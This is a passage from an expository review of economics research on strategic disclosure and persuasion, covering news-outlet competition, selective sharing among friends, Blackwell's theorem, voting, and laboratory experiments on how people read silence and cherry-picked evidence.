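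Suppose voters are considering a health bill. They all care equally about its effect on the quality of care but differ in how they weigh its effects on the deficit and on redistribution. Each news outlet has limited space, so more coverage of one effect means less of the others. Each voter follows one outlet and supports the bill if she expects it to be good for her.

A single outlet would cover only the quality of care, because that interests everyone. As more outlets enter, each serves a narrower group and gives more space to what that group cares about. Perego and Yuksel prove that this lowers the average correlation between two readers' opinions of the bill. In their model, the correlation is 0.5 with one outlet, 0.36 with two and about 0.25 with a great many. It would also be 0.5 if everyone knew all the bill's effects, since readers would then disagree only because they want different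 things.

Each reader also learns more about what the bill means for her, so the variance of her opinion doubles as the number of outlets grows from one to very many, though it is still only half of what it would be under full disclosure. But in a society of 22 people or more, competition leaves everyone worse off on average, because other people increasingly vote based on what matters only to them.

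Perego and Yuksel stress that this result requires both differences in what readers want and a limit on what an outlet can report. If readers all wanted the same thing, they would demand the same news, and without the limit every outlet would report everything. Readers diverge in their opinions about whether the bill is good for them personally, which doesn't mean they disagree about any one fact.

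The evidence for the model is indirect. Perego and Yuksel cite Cagé, who found that more competition among newspapers was associated with lower-quality information. They also cite a field experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which using social media made people's political preferences more polarised, but it didn't vary how many outlets people could choose from.

Differences in taste may not be necessary. In Jann and Schottmüller (2025), *Manufactured Ignorance*, readers have no prior biases and value news partly because they learn from it what their neighbours think. Outlets make their reporting less informative so that readers see them as less interchangeable, which lets the outlets charge more.

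### Friends who share only some of the news

*Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2023) studies people who get much of their news from friends. Suppose Nora and Omar want to know whether their town's new bus lanes have made journeys faster, and in fact they haven't. Each week, everyone has an 80% chance of seeing a report, and each report is right 70% of the time. People can pass a report on to their friends or keep quiet, but they can't alter it. Nora has four friends who pass on only favourable reports, and Omar has four who pass on only unfavourable ones.

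This doesn't drive Nora and Omar apart for long if they understand how their friends behave. When Nora's friends share nothing, she infers that they have probably seen unfavourable reports. Bowen and colleagues show that someone who makes this inference correctly always learns the truth eventually, however one-sided their friends are.

But suppose Nora and Omar think their friends hardly ever see a report, so they take silence to mean no news. Over 125 weeks, each person sees about 100 reports, 30 favourable and 70 unfavourable. Nora's friends pass on 120 favourable reports, so she counts 150 favourable and 70 unfavourable. Omar counts 30 favourable and 350 unfavourable. Over time, she becomes certain that the lanes have worked, and he becomes certain that they haven't.

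Private messages could not do this to two people who reasoned correctly from a common prior, because their beliefs could be 0.99 apart at most 2% of the time. The friends' selective sharing matters only because Nora misreads their silence.

How badly she must misread it depends on the quality of the reports. If her mistake is smaller, she still ends up certain of the wrong answer, but only if the reports are less accurate:

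| How often Nora thinks each friend sees a report (really 80%) | She ends up certain of the wrong answer if reports are right less than |
|---|---|
| 80% | never |
| 72% | 54% of the time |
| 40% | 68% of the time |
| Almost never | 83% of the time |

Minor misperceptions can distort what people learn, as Bowen and colleagues say, but only when the evidence is very weak. In one of their simulations, each person has 16 friends who share everything and 40 who share selectively, of whom 24 favour one side and 16 the other. Everyone underestimates by a tenth how often friends see reports. A person can then be led to the wrong answer only if reports are right less than about 51% of the time.

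Better reports can at first increase polarisation, which Bowen and colleagues measure by how evenly people divide between being certain of one answer and being certain of the other. If most people are wrong, an improvement that corrects some of them makes the split more even. Further improvement then reduces polarisation by bringing everyone to the truth.

Summaries can also help, even though they throw information away. If people saw only the majority verdict from each group of five reports, that verdict would be right 84% of the time, which is just enough for Nora to learn the truth even if she ignores silence completely.

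Bowen and colleagues apply the model to Gallup polls on whether the effects of global warming have already begun. In 1997, 46% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans said they had. By 2021, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans said so. The model can reproduce this change with modest misperceptions and slightly one-sided groups of friends, as long as the information is poor enough. The mechanism could therefore have produced the pattern, but the fit is weak evidence that it did. Nobody measured these people's friends or misperceptions, and the model could have fitted quite different trends with other assumptions about them.

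## Does the receiver choose better or worse with extreme beliefs?

Nora became certain of the wrong answer about the bus lanes because she misread her friends' silence. A receiver who knows how a sender picks his messages can also reach extreme beliefs, but those beliefs don't make her worse off on average as long as she decides alone.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell called one signal more informative than another if a person can do at least as well with it in every decision she might face. He proved that any signal is more informative than a noisier version of itself. When there are two possible states, he also proved the converse, that if signal X is not a noisier version of signal Y, a person can do better with X than with Y in some decision.

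A better signal can't lower the receiver's average payoff. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that someone with the better signal can always throw information away and so imitate someone with the worse one. Geometrically, the expected payoff from each action is a straight line when plotted against the receiver's belief. She always takes the action whose line is highest, so her payoff traces a curve that never bends downwards. Spreading her beliefs further around the same average can therefore raise her average payoff but can't lower it.

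But a higher variance doesn't guarantee a better decision. The two garage inspections from the start gave variances of 0.020 and 0.058. Suppose a dealer scraps a car only if the probability that its gearbox is sound falls below 0.015. The first inspection lowers that probability to 0.014 for 73% of cars. The second never lowers it below 0.02, so it is useless to him, even though it spreads beliefs more. This can happen because neither inspection is a noisier version of the other.

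### What the judge gains

The judge's average payoff is the share of verdicts she gets right. That share is 70% with no investigation. It is still 70% with the investigation that is best for the prosecutor, because the judge is right about all 400 acquittals but only half of the 600 convictions. Under full disclosure, she would get every verdict right.

The prosecutor gets the whole gain. The judge does no better, because the investigation replaces 300 wrongful acquittals with 300 wrongful convictions, which she considers equally bad.

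A stricter judge does no better by her own standards. If she minds a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, her threshold for convicting is 0.9. The prosecutor's best investigation then leads her to convict all 300 guilty defendants and about 33 innocent ones. She gets 97% of verdicts right instead of 70%, but to her the 33 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 300 wrongful acquittals they replace.

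The judge with a threshold of 0.5 does gain in some of the other cases from earlier sections:

| What the prosecutor can do | Judge's belief in guilt | Variance of belief | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| Commit to his best test | 0 or 0.5 | 0.06 | 70% |
| Show or hide conclusive proof, which he has half the time | 0.18 or 1 | 0.086 | 85% |
| Commit to a test without knowing her threshold | 0 or 0.75 | 0.135 | 90% |
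| Prove only findings of 0.8 or more | 0 or 0.8 | 0.15 | 92.5% |
| Full disclosure | 0 or 1 | 0.21 | 100% |

The receiver gains whenever good news moves her belief past the threshold where she is indifferent. A prosecutor who knows her threshold and can commit will never let that happen, so she does better by keeping it private.

### When a majority decides

Blackwell's theorem assumes that what the receiver gets doesn't depend on other people's choices, but in a vote it does. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants voters to approve a proposal. He commits to a test of the proposal whose result all the voters will see, and the proposal passes if enough of them vote for it.

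Their first example has three voters, which we can think of as three towns deciding whether to build a shared hospital. Nobody knows which town will get it, and each is equally likely to. The host town gains 1.1 after paying its share, and each of the others loses 1. Every town therefore expects to lose 0.3, so without further information all three vote no. If they knew the site, the two losing towns would vote the hospital down.

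The politician commissions a survey that rules out one of the two towns that won't get the hospital, chosen at random. Suppose it rules out town C. Towns A and B now each have an even chance of hosting, so they expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. If it rules out A or B instead, the other two towns vote yes for the same reason. So the hospital always goes ahead, and before the survey every town expects to lose 0.3.

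Every town votes in its own interest here. If town A alone decided, the survey would be worth 0.03 to it, since it would approve after the two encouraging results and refuse after the discouraging one. But a third of the time, A learns for certain that approval would hurt it, and the other two towns outvote it. The towns would have avoided the loss under either silence or full disclosure.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's test never leaves a majority of voters better off than no test. If two of three voters gained, he could make the test a little less informative, keep both their votes and get approval more often.

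The voters don't even need conflicting interests. Suppose three councillors, Ruth, Sam and Tess, vote on a tram line, and all of them would approve it if they knew it would be good and reject it otherwise. They differ only in how much they mind the bad outcomes. These numbers fit the conditions of Alonso and Câmara's second example:

| | Good (60%) | Poor (30%) | Terrible (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
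| Ruth | +1 | −1 | −6 | −0.3 |
| Sam | +1 | −2 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Tess | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | +0.35 |

Without a test, Ruth and Sam reject the line. One result of the politician's test means that the line will be good or poor with equal probability, which is just enough for Ruth to vote yes. The other means that it will be good or terrible, with odds of 3 to 1, which is just enough for Sam. Tess votes yes either way, so the line always passes, and Ruth and Sam each lose 0.3 on average.

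If approval had to be unanimous, the politician would need one message that satisfied everyone. His best test would screen out the terrible lines and pass the rest. Ruth would get 0.3, Sam would get 0, and Tess would get 0.45, more than the 0.35 she gets under majority rule. Alonso and Câmara prove that when voters rank the outcomes in the same order and would agree if they knew the facts, they all weakly prefer unanimity to any weaker rule.

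Full disclosure would give each councillor 0.6. They might try to get it by promising to reject any line that hasn't had a conclusive test. But Alonso and Câmara point out that the councillors wouldn't keep this promise, because a majority would still want to approve the line after a very encouraging but inconclusive test.

### Do confident beliefs get in the way of acting together?

The tram line example suggests that certainty can bring people into agreement. The councillors vote differently only while they are uncertain, and if they knew how the line would turn out, they would always vote the same way. This counts against the objection that Blackwell's theorem misses a social harm of confidence, that people who are certain may not compromise as unsure people can.

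In general, people with the same goals and beliefs can treat a public message as one person would, so it can't hurt them. Separate messages needn't hurt them either if they can agree on the best joint plan, because they can always agree to ignore the messages. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends Blackwell's ranking to information spread among several people.

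The objection is stronger when people want different things. Suppose the hospital is worth more, so that the host town gains 3 and the others still lose 1. As long as nobody knows the site, each town expects to gain 0.33, and all three vote yes. An opponent of the hospital can defeat it by publishing the site. Two towns then know that they will lose, so they vote no. Becoming certain of the site has made every town give up an expected gain of 0.33. Alonso and Câmara cite an earlier paper by Fernandez and Rodrik in which majorities also go wrong because voters' payoffs look different before and after they learn who wins.

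Diverging beliefs can do similar damage without being extreme. Suppose Nora and Omar can buy a car only together, and both think its gearbox is sound with probability 0.5. Each gains 3 if the gearbox is sound and loses 2 if it is worn, so each wants to buy if they think the probability that it is sound is above 0.4. Without any message, they buy, and each expects to gain 0.5.

Now the seller's rival makes the announcement, described earlier, that links the gearbox's condition to which garage is good. It moves Nora's and Omar's beliefs either to 0.3 and 0.8 or to 0.7 and 0.2, so one of them always refuses and they never buy. If each could have bought a car like this alone, the announcement would have been worth 0.25 to Nora and 0.5 to Omar, by their own estimates. Because they have to agree, it leaves each of them 0.5 worse off.

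So the models partly support the objection. A message that makes everyone equally confident harms a group only if its members have conflicting interests, but one that makes their beliefs diverge can harm them even if they all want a sound car.

### When the chance to disclose changes the facts

Blackwell's theorem compares signals about a state that is already fixed. But a sender who chooses what to disclose may also take actions that affect the state, and Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) find in *Disclosure and Choice* that this leads him to take bad risks.

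In the model, an agent secretly picks a project. He may later get conclusive evidence of the outcome, which he can show or hide. An observer then estimates the outcome, and the agent wants her estimate to be high. One of the paper's applications is a politician who chooses a policy and faces an election before its results are public. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that a safe policy is worth 4 to voters for certain and a risky one is worth 0 or 6 with equal probability. The politician cares only about what voters think his policy is worth, and he has evidence 40% of the time.

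If voters expected the safe policy, they would interpret his silence as a 4. He could then switch to the risky policy, show a 6 and hide a 0. Their estimate would average 4.4, so the safe policy can't be an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, he picks the risky policy and they know it. He shows a 6 in 20% of cases and is silent otherwise, and silence leads them to estimate

$$\frac{0.6 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 0}{0.6 + 0.2} = 2.25.$$

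The voters' estimates average 3, which is what the policy is worth, so he hasn't fooled them. Switching to the safe policy wouldn't help him, because he could show a 4 only 40% of the time and their estimates would average 2.95. He would like to promise them the safe policy, but they can't see which one he picks. Ben-Porath and colleagues conclude that he would be better off with no control over the information. So would the voters, who now get a policy worth 3 instead of 4.

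The voters' estimates have a variance of 2.25 here, compared with zero under the safe policy. Each estimate is correct given what the voters have seen, but the estimates vary because of a risk that the politician took only because he could hide a bad result.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that if two projects have the same average outcome and one is riskier throughout the range of possible outcomes, the agent never picks the less risky one. He will also accept a somewhat lower average to get more risk. But if no outcome is worse than zero, he still gets at least half of what the best project would give him, and at least three quarters if a quarter of his payoff depends on the true outcome. If he always has evidence, he ends up disclosing every outcome, so he gains nothing by taking more risk.

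A rival who can publish bad results pushes the politician the other way, toward the safe policy. Suppose the safe policy is worth 4 and the risky one is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The rival has evidence half the time, and the politician never does. If voters expected the risky policy, they would estimate its value at 6.67 when the rival stayed silent. The politician would then do better by choosing the safe policy, because their estimate would average 5.33 instead of 5. He therefore chooses the safe policy, even though the risky one is worth 5 on average. When he and his rival are equally likely to have evidence, the two distortions cancel out and he picks the best policy.

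### A receiver who misreads the selection

A receiver's confidence matches how often she is right only if she knows how the sender chose what to show her. Dai and colleagues use the term *naive belief* for what she would believe if she assumed the results she sees were the only ones.

Suppose a gearbox is equally likely to be sound or worn, and the seller has ten garages inspect it, each of which is right 80% of the time. He shows the buyer only the passes. She takes each pass at face value and doesn't ask about other inspections, so one pass raises her belief that the gearbox is sound to 0.8, and two raise it to 0.94. Of 1,000 cars, practically all of the 500 with sound gearboxes get at least two passes, but so do 312 of the 500 with worn ones. When she is at least 94% sure that a gearbox is sound, she is therefore right only 62% of the time. A buyer who allowed for the missing results would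 be that sure about at most 11% of worn gearboxes.

These mistakes can make her worse off than if she had heard nothing. Say she gains 1 from buying a sound car and loses 3 on a worn one, so she should buy only if her belief is at least 0.75. Her average payoff is:

- 0 with no inspection, since she doesn't buy
- 0.1 with a single inspection whose result she always sees
- 0.47 with the seller's ten inspections, if she knows that he had ten and counts the missing ones as fails
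- −0.84 with the same ten inspections, if she takes the passes at face value

Her problem is that she reacts too strongly to the passes. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how harmful overreaction can be. In one example, a person can do nothing or take a gamble that wins 20 or loses 30, so she should gamble only if her probability of winning is at least 0.6. That probability starts at 0.5, and a message should move it to 0 or 9/16. A Bayesian would do nothing either way. If she overreacts and treats 9/16 as 5/8, she takes the gamble and loses about 1.9 on average. Raising the stakes can make such losses arbitrarily large.

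A receiver who reacts too weakly to information is safer than one who reacts too strongly. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin and, later, Braghieri with showing that a receiver whose beliefs always lie between the prior and the correct posterior never does worse than she would with no information. For instance, an investor who assumes a silent manager has no news does what she would have done anyway, and she chooses correctly when he shows proof.

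Even so, extra information can hurt someone who underreacts. Suppose a person facing the same gamble moves only halfway from her prior to the correct belief. If her message makes the correct belief either 0 or 3/4, she earns 5 on average. If a more informative message makes it 0, 5/8 or 7/8, she earns only 4.6, because she is too cautious to gamble when the correct belief is 5/8.

Whitmeyer proves that, among rules that always distort a given correct belief in the same way, only Bayes' rule ensures that more information never hurts and always helps in some decision. With two states, the only other continuous rules under which more information never hurts are forms of *extreme-belief aversion*. For example, someone might update correctly but never let her belief go above 0.95. She gives up some gains, but more information can't make her worse off. The buyer's error is different because its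 size depends on how many inspections the seller ran. Even so, she would not have bought if she had refused to let her belief go above 0.7.

Misreading doesn't always lead to extreme beliefs. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, study two advocates who want to move a receiver's estimate in opposite directions. Each has a large pool of genuine findings and shows only the ones that suit him. She averages what she sees without allowing for the selection. In their example, a fifth of the findings are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. If each advocate gets half of her attention, one shows only 9s and the other only 4s, and her estimate is 6.5.

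Her estimate would still be 6.5 if four fifths of the findings were 9s and the true average were 8. So if averages of 5 and 8 were equally likely, she would do just as well by ignoring both advocates and keeping her prior estimate. Cao and Sun prove that when both pools come from the same source and each advocate can move all his exposure to his best items, she never does better than this, however the two share her attention. They assume she doesn't correct for selection at all, whereas the experiments they cite found that people do correct for it, but too little.

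## Do people in experiments draw the predicted conclusions?

The receiver in Cao and Sun's model ignores selection, while receivers in most of the other models account for it correctly. People in experiments fall in between. They discount silence and cherry-picked evidence, but not enough, so they tend to believe what the sender wants slightly more than they should. Whether this makes their beliefs too moderate or too extreme depends on what they should have concluded.

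### Reading silence

The unravelling argument implies that a sender known to have evidence will show it and that silence means the worst. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game between one sender and one receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and senders who reported expecting more lenient receivers withheld more.

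These expectations were accurate on average, so hiding bad news was sensible. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their beliefs were too moderate when they should have been nearly sure that the news was bad.

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this mistake with 414 students at Columbia and New York University. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were marked A, 25% B, 20% C and 10% D. In the yellow urn, the shares were 10%, 20%, 25% and 45%.

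The sender sees the colour of the urn and some balls drawn from it. He can show or hide the balls but not fake them. The receiver then states her probability that the urn is red. The sender earns more the higher that probability is, while the receiver is paid in a way that rewards stating her true belief. Each subject played 30 rounds in one role, with a new partner each time, and the main results come from the last 15.

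In the simplest version, the sender has one ball. He should show any A, B or C and is indifferent about showing a D, so in equilibrium he shows at least 78% of the balls. Senders showed 66%. When receivers saw nothing, the probability they stated was 10 percentage points too high, given how senders actually behaved. When they saw a ball, it was 5 points too high. In a version where the sender had three balls and could show all of them, receivers' estimates were 15 points too high when he showed none. When he showed all three, their error was not statistically significant.

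Senders sometimes overestimate how suspicious receivers will be. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* compares senders who can disclose one attribute of a product or person with senders who can disclose two. Senders with two attributes revealed more bad news because they expected receivers to be especially suspicious of someone who showed one and hid the other. Receivers weren't any more suspicious, so they were better informed only because of the senders' mistake.

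How people read silence also depends on what they want to be true. Hagenbach and Saucet (2024), in *Motivated Skepticism*, had subjects play disclosure games about either a neutral fact or one that mattered to the receiver's self-image. They also varied whether being suspicious of a message led receivers to a welcome or unwelcome conclusion about themselves. Compared with the neutral games, receivers were significantly less suspicious when the conclusion was unwelcome and no more suspicious when it was welcome.

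So vanity kept some people from an extreme belief they should have reached, but didn't push others towards one. Hagenbach and Saucet offer two explanations. A receiver may work out what the silence means and then adjust her belief to something more comfortable. Or she may reason in steps and stop early when she doesn't like where the steps lead.

### Cherry-picked evidence

In Farina and colleagues' other treatments, the sender had 10 or 50 balls but could show at most one or three. Everyone knew these numbers. A sender with 50 balls almost certainly has an A, whichever urn they came from, so if he always shows his best ball, an A should leave the receiver's probability at 0.50. If he had only one ball, an A should raise it to 0.82.

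Receivers who saw an A stated 0.82 on average when the sender had one ball and 0.64 when he had 50. Because some senders with 50 balls didn't always show their best one, the right answer was about 0.55 rather than 0.50, according to Farina and colleagues' regression. So receivers made about two thirds of the correction they should have. This time, the same leniency made them too extreme, since the message should have left them close to the prior.

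Farina and colleagues measure how much senders reveal by the correlation between the colour of the urn and the belief of a receiver who reads their behaviour correctly. The square of this correlation is the variance of her belief as a share of what it would be under full disclosure:

| Balls the sender has | Most he can show | Predicted share | Share given senders' actual behaviour | How far actual receivers overestimated |
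|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19% | 21% | 7 points |
| 10 | 1 | 14% | 18% | 12 points |
| 50 | 1 | under 1% | 14% | 10 points |
| 3 | 3 | 48% | 53% | 5 points |
| 10 | 3 | 71% | 67% | 5 points |
| 50 | 3 | 5% | 15% | 12 points |

The last column shows that actual receivers broke the averaging constraint in every treatment. On average, the probability they gave to a red urn was 5 to 12 percentage points higher than the share of urns that were red.

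Receivers also reacted too weakly to differences between messages. When the sender could show one ball, a ball one letter better raised their probability by 15 points, when it should have raised it by 19. With three balls, an average one letter better raised it by 27 points instead of 33. Their beliefs were therefore too high and too close together, and they overestimated most after weak messages.

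With 50 balls, senders revealed much more than predicted. Most showed their best balls whatever the colour of the urn, but a minority did so only when the urn was red and often showed their worst balls when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues call these senders *deception averse*, because they cannot lie but seem reluctant to mislead. In the treatment with 50 balls and three on show, 17% of senders behaved this way, and they earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who played roughly as predicted. Their choices move a receiver's belief towards the truth whether the urn is red or yellow.

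But receivers used little of this extra information. In the same treatment, the correlation between the colour of the urn and what receivers said was 0.15, although it could have been 0.39.

Farina and colleagues show that they can account for the pattern of receivers' mistakes by assuming that a constant share of receivers across treatments takes evidence at face value and learns nothing from silence, while the rest reason correctly. After silence, the naive receivers stay at the prior when they should move towards 0. After seeing one ball picked from 50, they move to 0.82 when they should stay near the prior.

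### A claim with one card to back it

Senders often mix evidence with claims they can't prove. A job applicant, for instance, describes all his skills but can demonstrate only a few. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, studied this with 192 students at the University of Nottingham over 30 rounds. The sender gets two cards, each worth 1 to 9, and the hand is good if they add up to at least 11. He can claim anything about both cards, but the receiver sees only one of them before she accepts or rejects the hand. He always wants her to accept, and she wants to accept only good hands.

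In half the sessions, the sender chose which card to show. In the other half, the receiver chose after hearing the sender's claims. The game has many equilibria, and in those that are best for the receiver, she accepts exactly the hands that contain a 7 or higher. She then judges 81% of hands correctly, whoever chooses the card.

Senders told the truth about at least 85% of good hands and fewer than 20% of bad ones. If a bad hand contained a high card, they usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other. As the cheap-talk models would lead us to expect, they were most honest when lying was least likely to help them. When senders chose the card, they admitted to 25% of the bad hands without a 7 or higher, which receivers would probably have rejected anyway, but to only 7% of those with such a card.

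Receivers were right 77% of the time when senders chose the card and 78% when receivers chose it. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time, and the best possible response to these senders would have been right 83% and 85% of the time, respectively. In both cases, receivers got about three quarters of the possible improvement over rejecting every hand.

Receivers were again too lenient after weak evidence. When the sender chose which card to show and showed a 6, the hand was usually bad, but receivers accepted more than 40% of the time if he had claimed it was good. They almost always accepted after an 8 or a 9, correctly. Burdea and colleagues recorded decisions, not beliefs, so we can't tell whether receivers who accepted after a 6 thought the hand was probably good or were just careless. But if the choices do reflect their beliefs, those beliefs were too moderate after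 bad news and about right after good news.

### Announcing the rule in advance

In the experiments so far, the sender chooses what to reveal after he knows the facts. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) varies how far he can commit beforehand and whether he can lie. The figures below come from an earlier version (2019), which reports on 384 students at New York University.

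The game is close to the prosecutor's. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver wins $2 if she guesses its colour, and the sender wins $2 if she guesses red. He first announces a rule that gives the probability of each message for each colour. Then he learns the colour and can secretly change the rule. The message comes from the announced rule with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise from the changed one. (This probability works like the credibility of the central bank in Lipnowski and colleagues' model.)

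In half the treatments, the sender can say "red" or "blue" whatever the ball's colour. In the others, he must either tell the truth or stay silent by sending a neutral message. If the announced rule always applies, the prediction is the same in both cases. Under the sender's best rule, the receiver is certain the ball is blue a third of the time, and otherwise believes it is red with probability 0.5. If he can lie, he does this by saying "red" for every red ball and half the blue ones, and if he can't, he stays silent about those balls and reveals the rest.

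Fréchette and colleagues calculate how much higher a Bayesian's average belief in red would be when the ball is red than when it is blue. This difference equals the variance of her belief as a share of what it would be under full disclosure, so it measures dispersion directly:

| How often the announced rule applies | Evidence, predicted | Evidence, observed | Talk, predicted | Talk, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
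| 20% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 11% |
| 80% | 40% | 78% | 25% | 24% |
| 100% | 25% | 69% | 25% | 30% |

As predicted, being able to commit makes beliefs more dispersed when senders can lie and less dispersed when they cannot. But when senders cannot lie, the change is far smaller than predicted. Senders who could have kept receivers' beliefs at 0.5 most of the time told them nearly everything, so receivers should have ended up with much more extreme beliefs than the theory predicts.

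With talk, the average spread is close to the prediction, but senders vary a lot. Fréchette and colleagues also calculate the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a Bayesian would make. With full commitment and talk it is 0.34, while the theory predicts 0.50. Senders therefore communicated less than predicted as measured by the correlation, and slightly more as measured by the spread. This can happen if some senders reveal nearly everything while others reveal slightly too little to change a guess. For example, a message that raises the receiver's belief that the ball is red from 0.33 to 0.45 adds to the variance of her beliefs, but she still guesses blue.

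Fréchette and colleagues think some senders are *commitment blind*: they announce the rule they would follow if they couldn't bind themselves. With talk, such a sender always says "red", so the receiver learns nothing. With evidence, he proves the ball is red whenever it is, so the receiver can infer from silence that the ball is blue. Dislike of lying cannot explain both patterns, because it would make senders reveal more in the talk treatments too.

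Some senders take commitment into account. When the announced rule applied 80% of the time and senders could lie, the rules they announced gave a correlation of 0.43, while the rules they changed to gave only 0.02. So on average they promised to be informative and then went back on it. Fréchette and colleagues also describe persuasion experiments with simpler tasks, where results came closer to the theory. In one, by Nguyen, senders picked from a short list of ready-made rules, and a large share chose the best one given how receivers behaved.

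Receivers seemed to understand what commitment means. Their guesses hardly depended on the announced rule when it applied 20% of the time, but depended on it strongly when it always applied. In that case, they also responded to silence much as they did to the word "red" when both justified the same belief. This suggests that people have no special difficulty with silence once they know the rule behind it, but find it hard to work out the rule from the sender's motives.

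But they were far from perfect Bayesians. Most guessed red once the justified belief passed a personal threshold, which wasn't always 0.5. With full commitment and talk, the correlation between the ball's colour and their actual guesses was only 0.22.

### Two receivers of the same message

None of these experiments measures whether opinions diverge among people who receive the same message from a strategic sender. Andreoni and Mylovanov's experiment, which Danenberg cites, found that shared information can make people's opinions diverge, but no sender chose that information to serve their own interests.

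The results do give some reason to expect divergence. If the receivers who saw an A picked from 50 balls were a mixture of people who took it at face value and people who read it correctly, then the observed average of 0.64 implies that about a third were at 0.82 and the rest at 0.55. The beliefs of the two groups would then differ by 0.27 after the same message, although everyone started from the same prior. But the average would also be 0.64 if everyone had said 0.64, so we can't infer from it how far apart receivers were.

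Hagenbach and Saucet's result also suggests that an employee may read less into her employer's silence about how she did in an assessment than an indifferent colleague would. A rival who would enjoy her failure should read the silence about as the colleague does, since people weren't more suspicious when the conclusion was welcome. Both would be easy to test by showing two people the same message and asking each for a probability.

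### Small stakes, students and simple urns

Subjects had little money at stake. They earned about $31 for 75 minutes in Farina and colleagues' experiment, $37 for 100 minutes in Fréchette and colleagues' and £13 for 90 minutes in Burdea and colleagues', including show-up payments. Under Farina and colleagues' scoring rule, a receiver who reports a probability that is wrong by 10 percentage points lowers her chance of winning 90 cents by one percentage point, an average loss of less than a cent.

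This is a serious objection to the exact size of the errors, since someone buying a house would presumably think harder, but it doesn't explain why the errors favour the sender. If receivers had guessed carelessly around the middle of the scale, their guesses would have been too low after good evidence about as often as too high after bad evidence. Instead, receivers moved too far from the middle when they saw an A picked from 50 balls.

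Businesses also hide bad news outside the laboratory, where more money is at stake. Farina and colleagues cite field studies by Mathios on nutrition labels and by Jin and Leslie on restaurant hygiene grades, and both found more concealment than the unravelling theory predicts. This would happen if customers judged silence too leniently, but also if disclosure were costly.

All the subjects in the three experiments with the most detailed results were university students. They are probably more comfortable with probability than most people, so the public might make larger mistakes. But many people have years of experience with salesmen, which might help them draw better conclusions in a real sale than in an experiment with urns.

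The objection that the facts are too simple has a better answer. Farina and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the state could take more than two values but each piece of evidence could take only two, and they asked for beliefs in a different way. The conclusions were very similar wherever the two designs were comparable. In Burdea and colleagues' experiment, senders could have any of 81 hands, and receivers were also too lenient after weak evidence.

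Experience helps, but not enough to remove the errors. In many of Farina and colleagues' treatments, receivers became more suspicious over the session while senders became more selective. Although receivers learned the colour of the urn and every ball the sender could have shown after each round, they were still too optimistic in the last 15 rounds. In Burdea and colleagues' experiment, receivers became slightly stricter in the first five rounds and then stopped changing.

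These are good conditions for learning. Buyers and voters rarely find out what a sender left out or how much evidence he had to choose from. Farina and colleagues told receivers how much evidence the sender had, so that any mistake would come from poor reasoning about selection and not from a wrong guess about the amount. Outside the laboratory, people can make both mistakes.

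## Which disclosure rules make beliefs more or less extreme?

If receivers share a prior, banning disclosure and requiring full disclosure both leave them in complete agreement. But the ban minimises the dispersion of their beliefs across possible states, while full disclosure maximises it. A legislator who wants to reduce polarisation could therefore choose either rule if she means disagreement, but would choose the ban if she means dispersion.

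When receivers start from different priors, only full disclosure removes the differences between their beliefs. After a ban on disclosure, Nora still puts the probability that the gearbox is sound at 0.5, and Omar puts it at 0.1. Kartik and colleagues note that a message revealing the state leaves any two people with the same belief, whatever they believed before. Such a message also makes their beliefs as extreme as possible, because each person becomes certain of the state.

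Accuracy is a third aim. Full disclosure makes beliefs both extreme and accurate, but other rules can change how extreme beliefs are without helping anyone make better choices.

### Reporting every result

The simplest rule requires a sender to show all the evidence he has. For the manager who has evidence half the time, this makes investors' estimates both more extreme and more accurate, because they now see the bad news he would have hidden. The variance of their estimates rises from 0.026 to 0.042.

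The rule also removes a reason to take bad risks. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' example, a politician has evidence 40% of the time, and he chooses a risky policy worth 3 on average over a safe one worth 4 because he can hide a bad outcome. If he had to show whatever evidence he had, switching to the risky policy would lower voters' average estimate from 4 to 3.6, so he would keep the safe one.

But a duty to report results doesn't control which tests the sender runs. The prosecutor already reports every result, and the judge still gets only 70% of verdicts right, the same as with no investigation.

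The duty can help the sender at the receiver's expense, so a company that faces suspicious doctors can have good reason to support it. Take the doctor who prescribes a drug sometimes from a belief of 1/3 and always from 2/3. These thresholds fit the following payoffs. If she prescribes the drug sometimes, she gains 2 when it works and loses 1 when it doesn't, and if she always prescribes it, she gains or loses 3. If the company had to report every trial, it would move her belief to 0 or 1/3, and she would gain nothing on average. Without the duty, if she thinks the company could be hiding any number of trials, there is an equilibrium in which its first trial fully reveals whether the drug works, and she gains 0.6 on average.

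Few doctors are this suspicious. Dai and colleagues mention that Merck delayed releasing data from trials linking its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and that GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could induce suicidal thoughts in teenagers. Reporting rules matter much more for receivers who take what they see at face value.

Recall the seller who has ten garages inspect a car, each of them right 80% of the time, and the buyer who ignores missing results. With the same prior and payoffs as before, here is how she does under four rules:

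| What the seller must show | Worn gearboxes she is at least 94% sure are sound | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever results he likes | 62% | −0.84 |
| An unbroken record from the first inspection, which he can end when he likes | 6% | 0.12 |
| All ten results | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| The result of the only inspection he may order | 0% | 0.10 |

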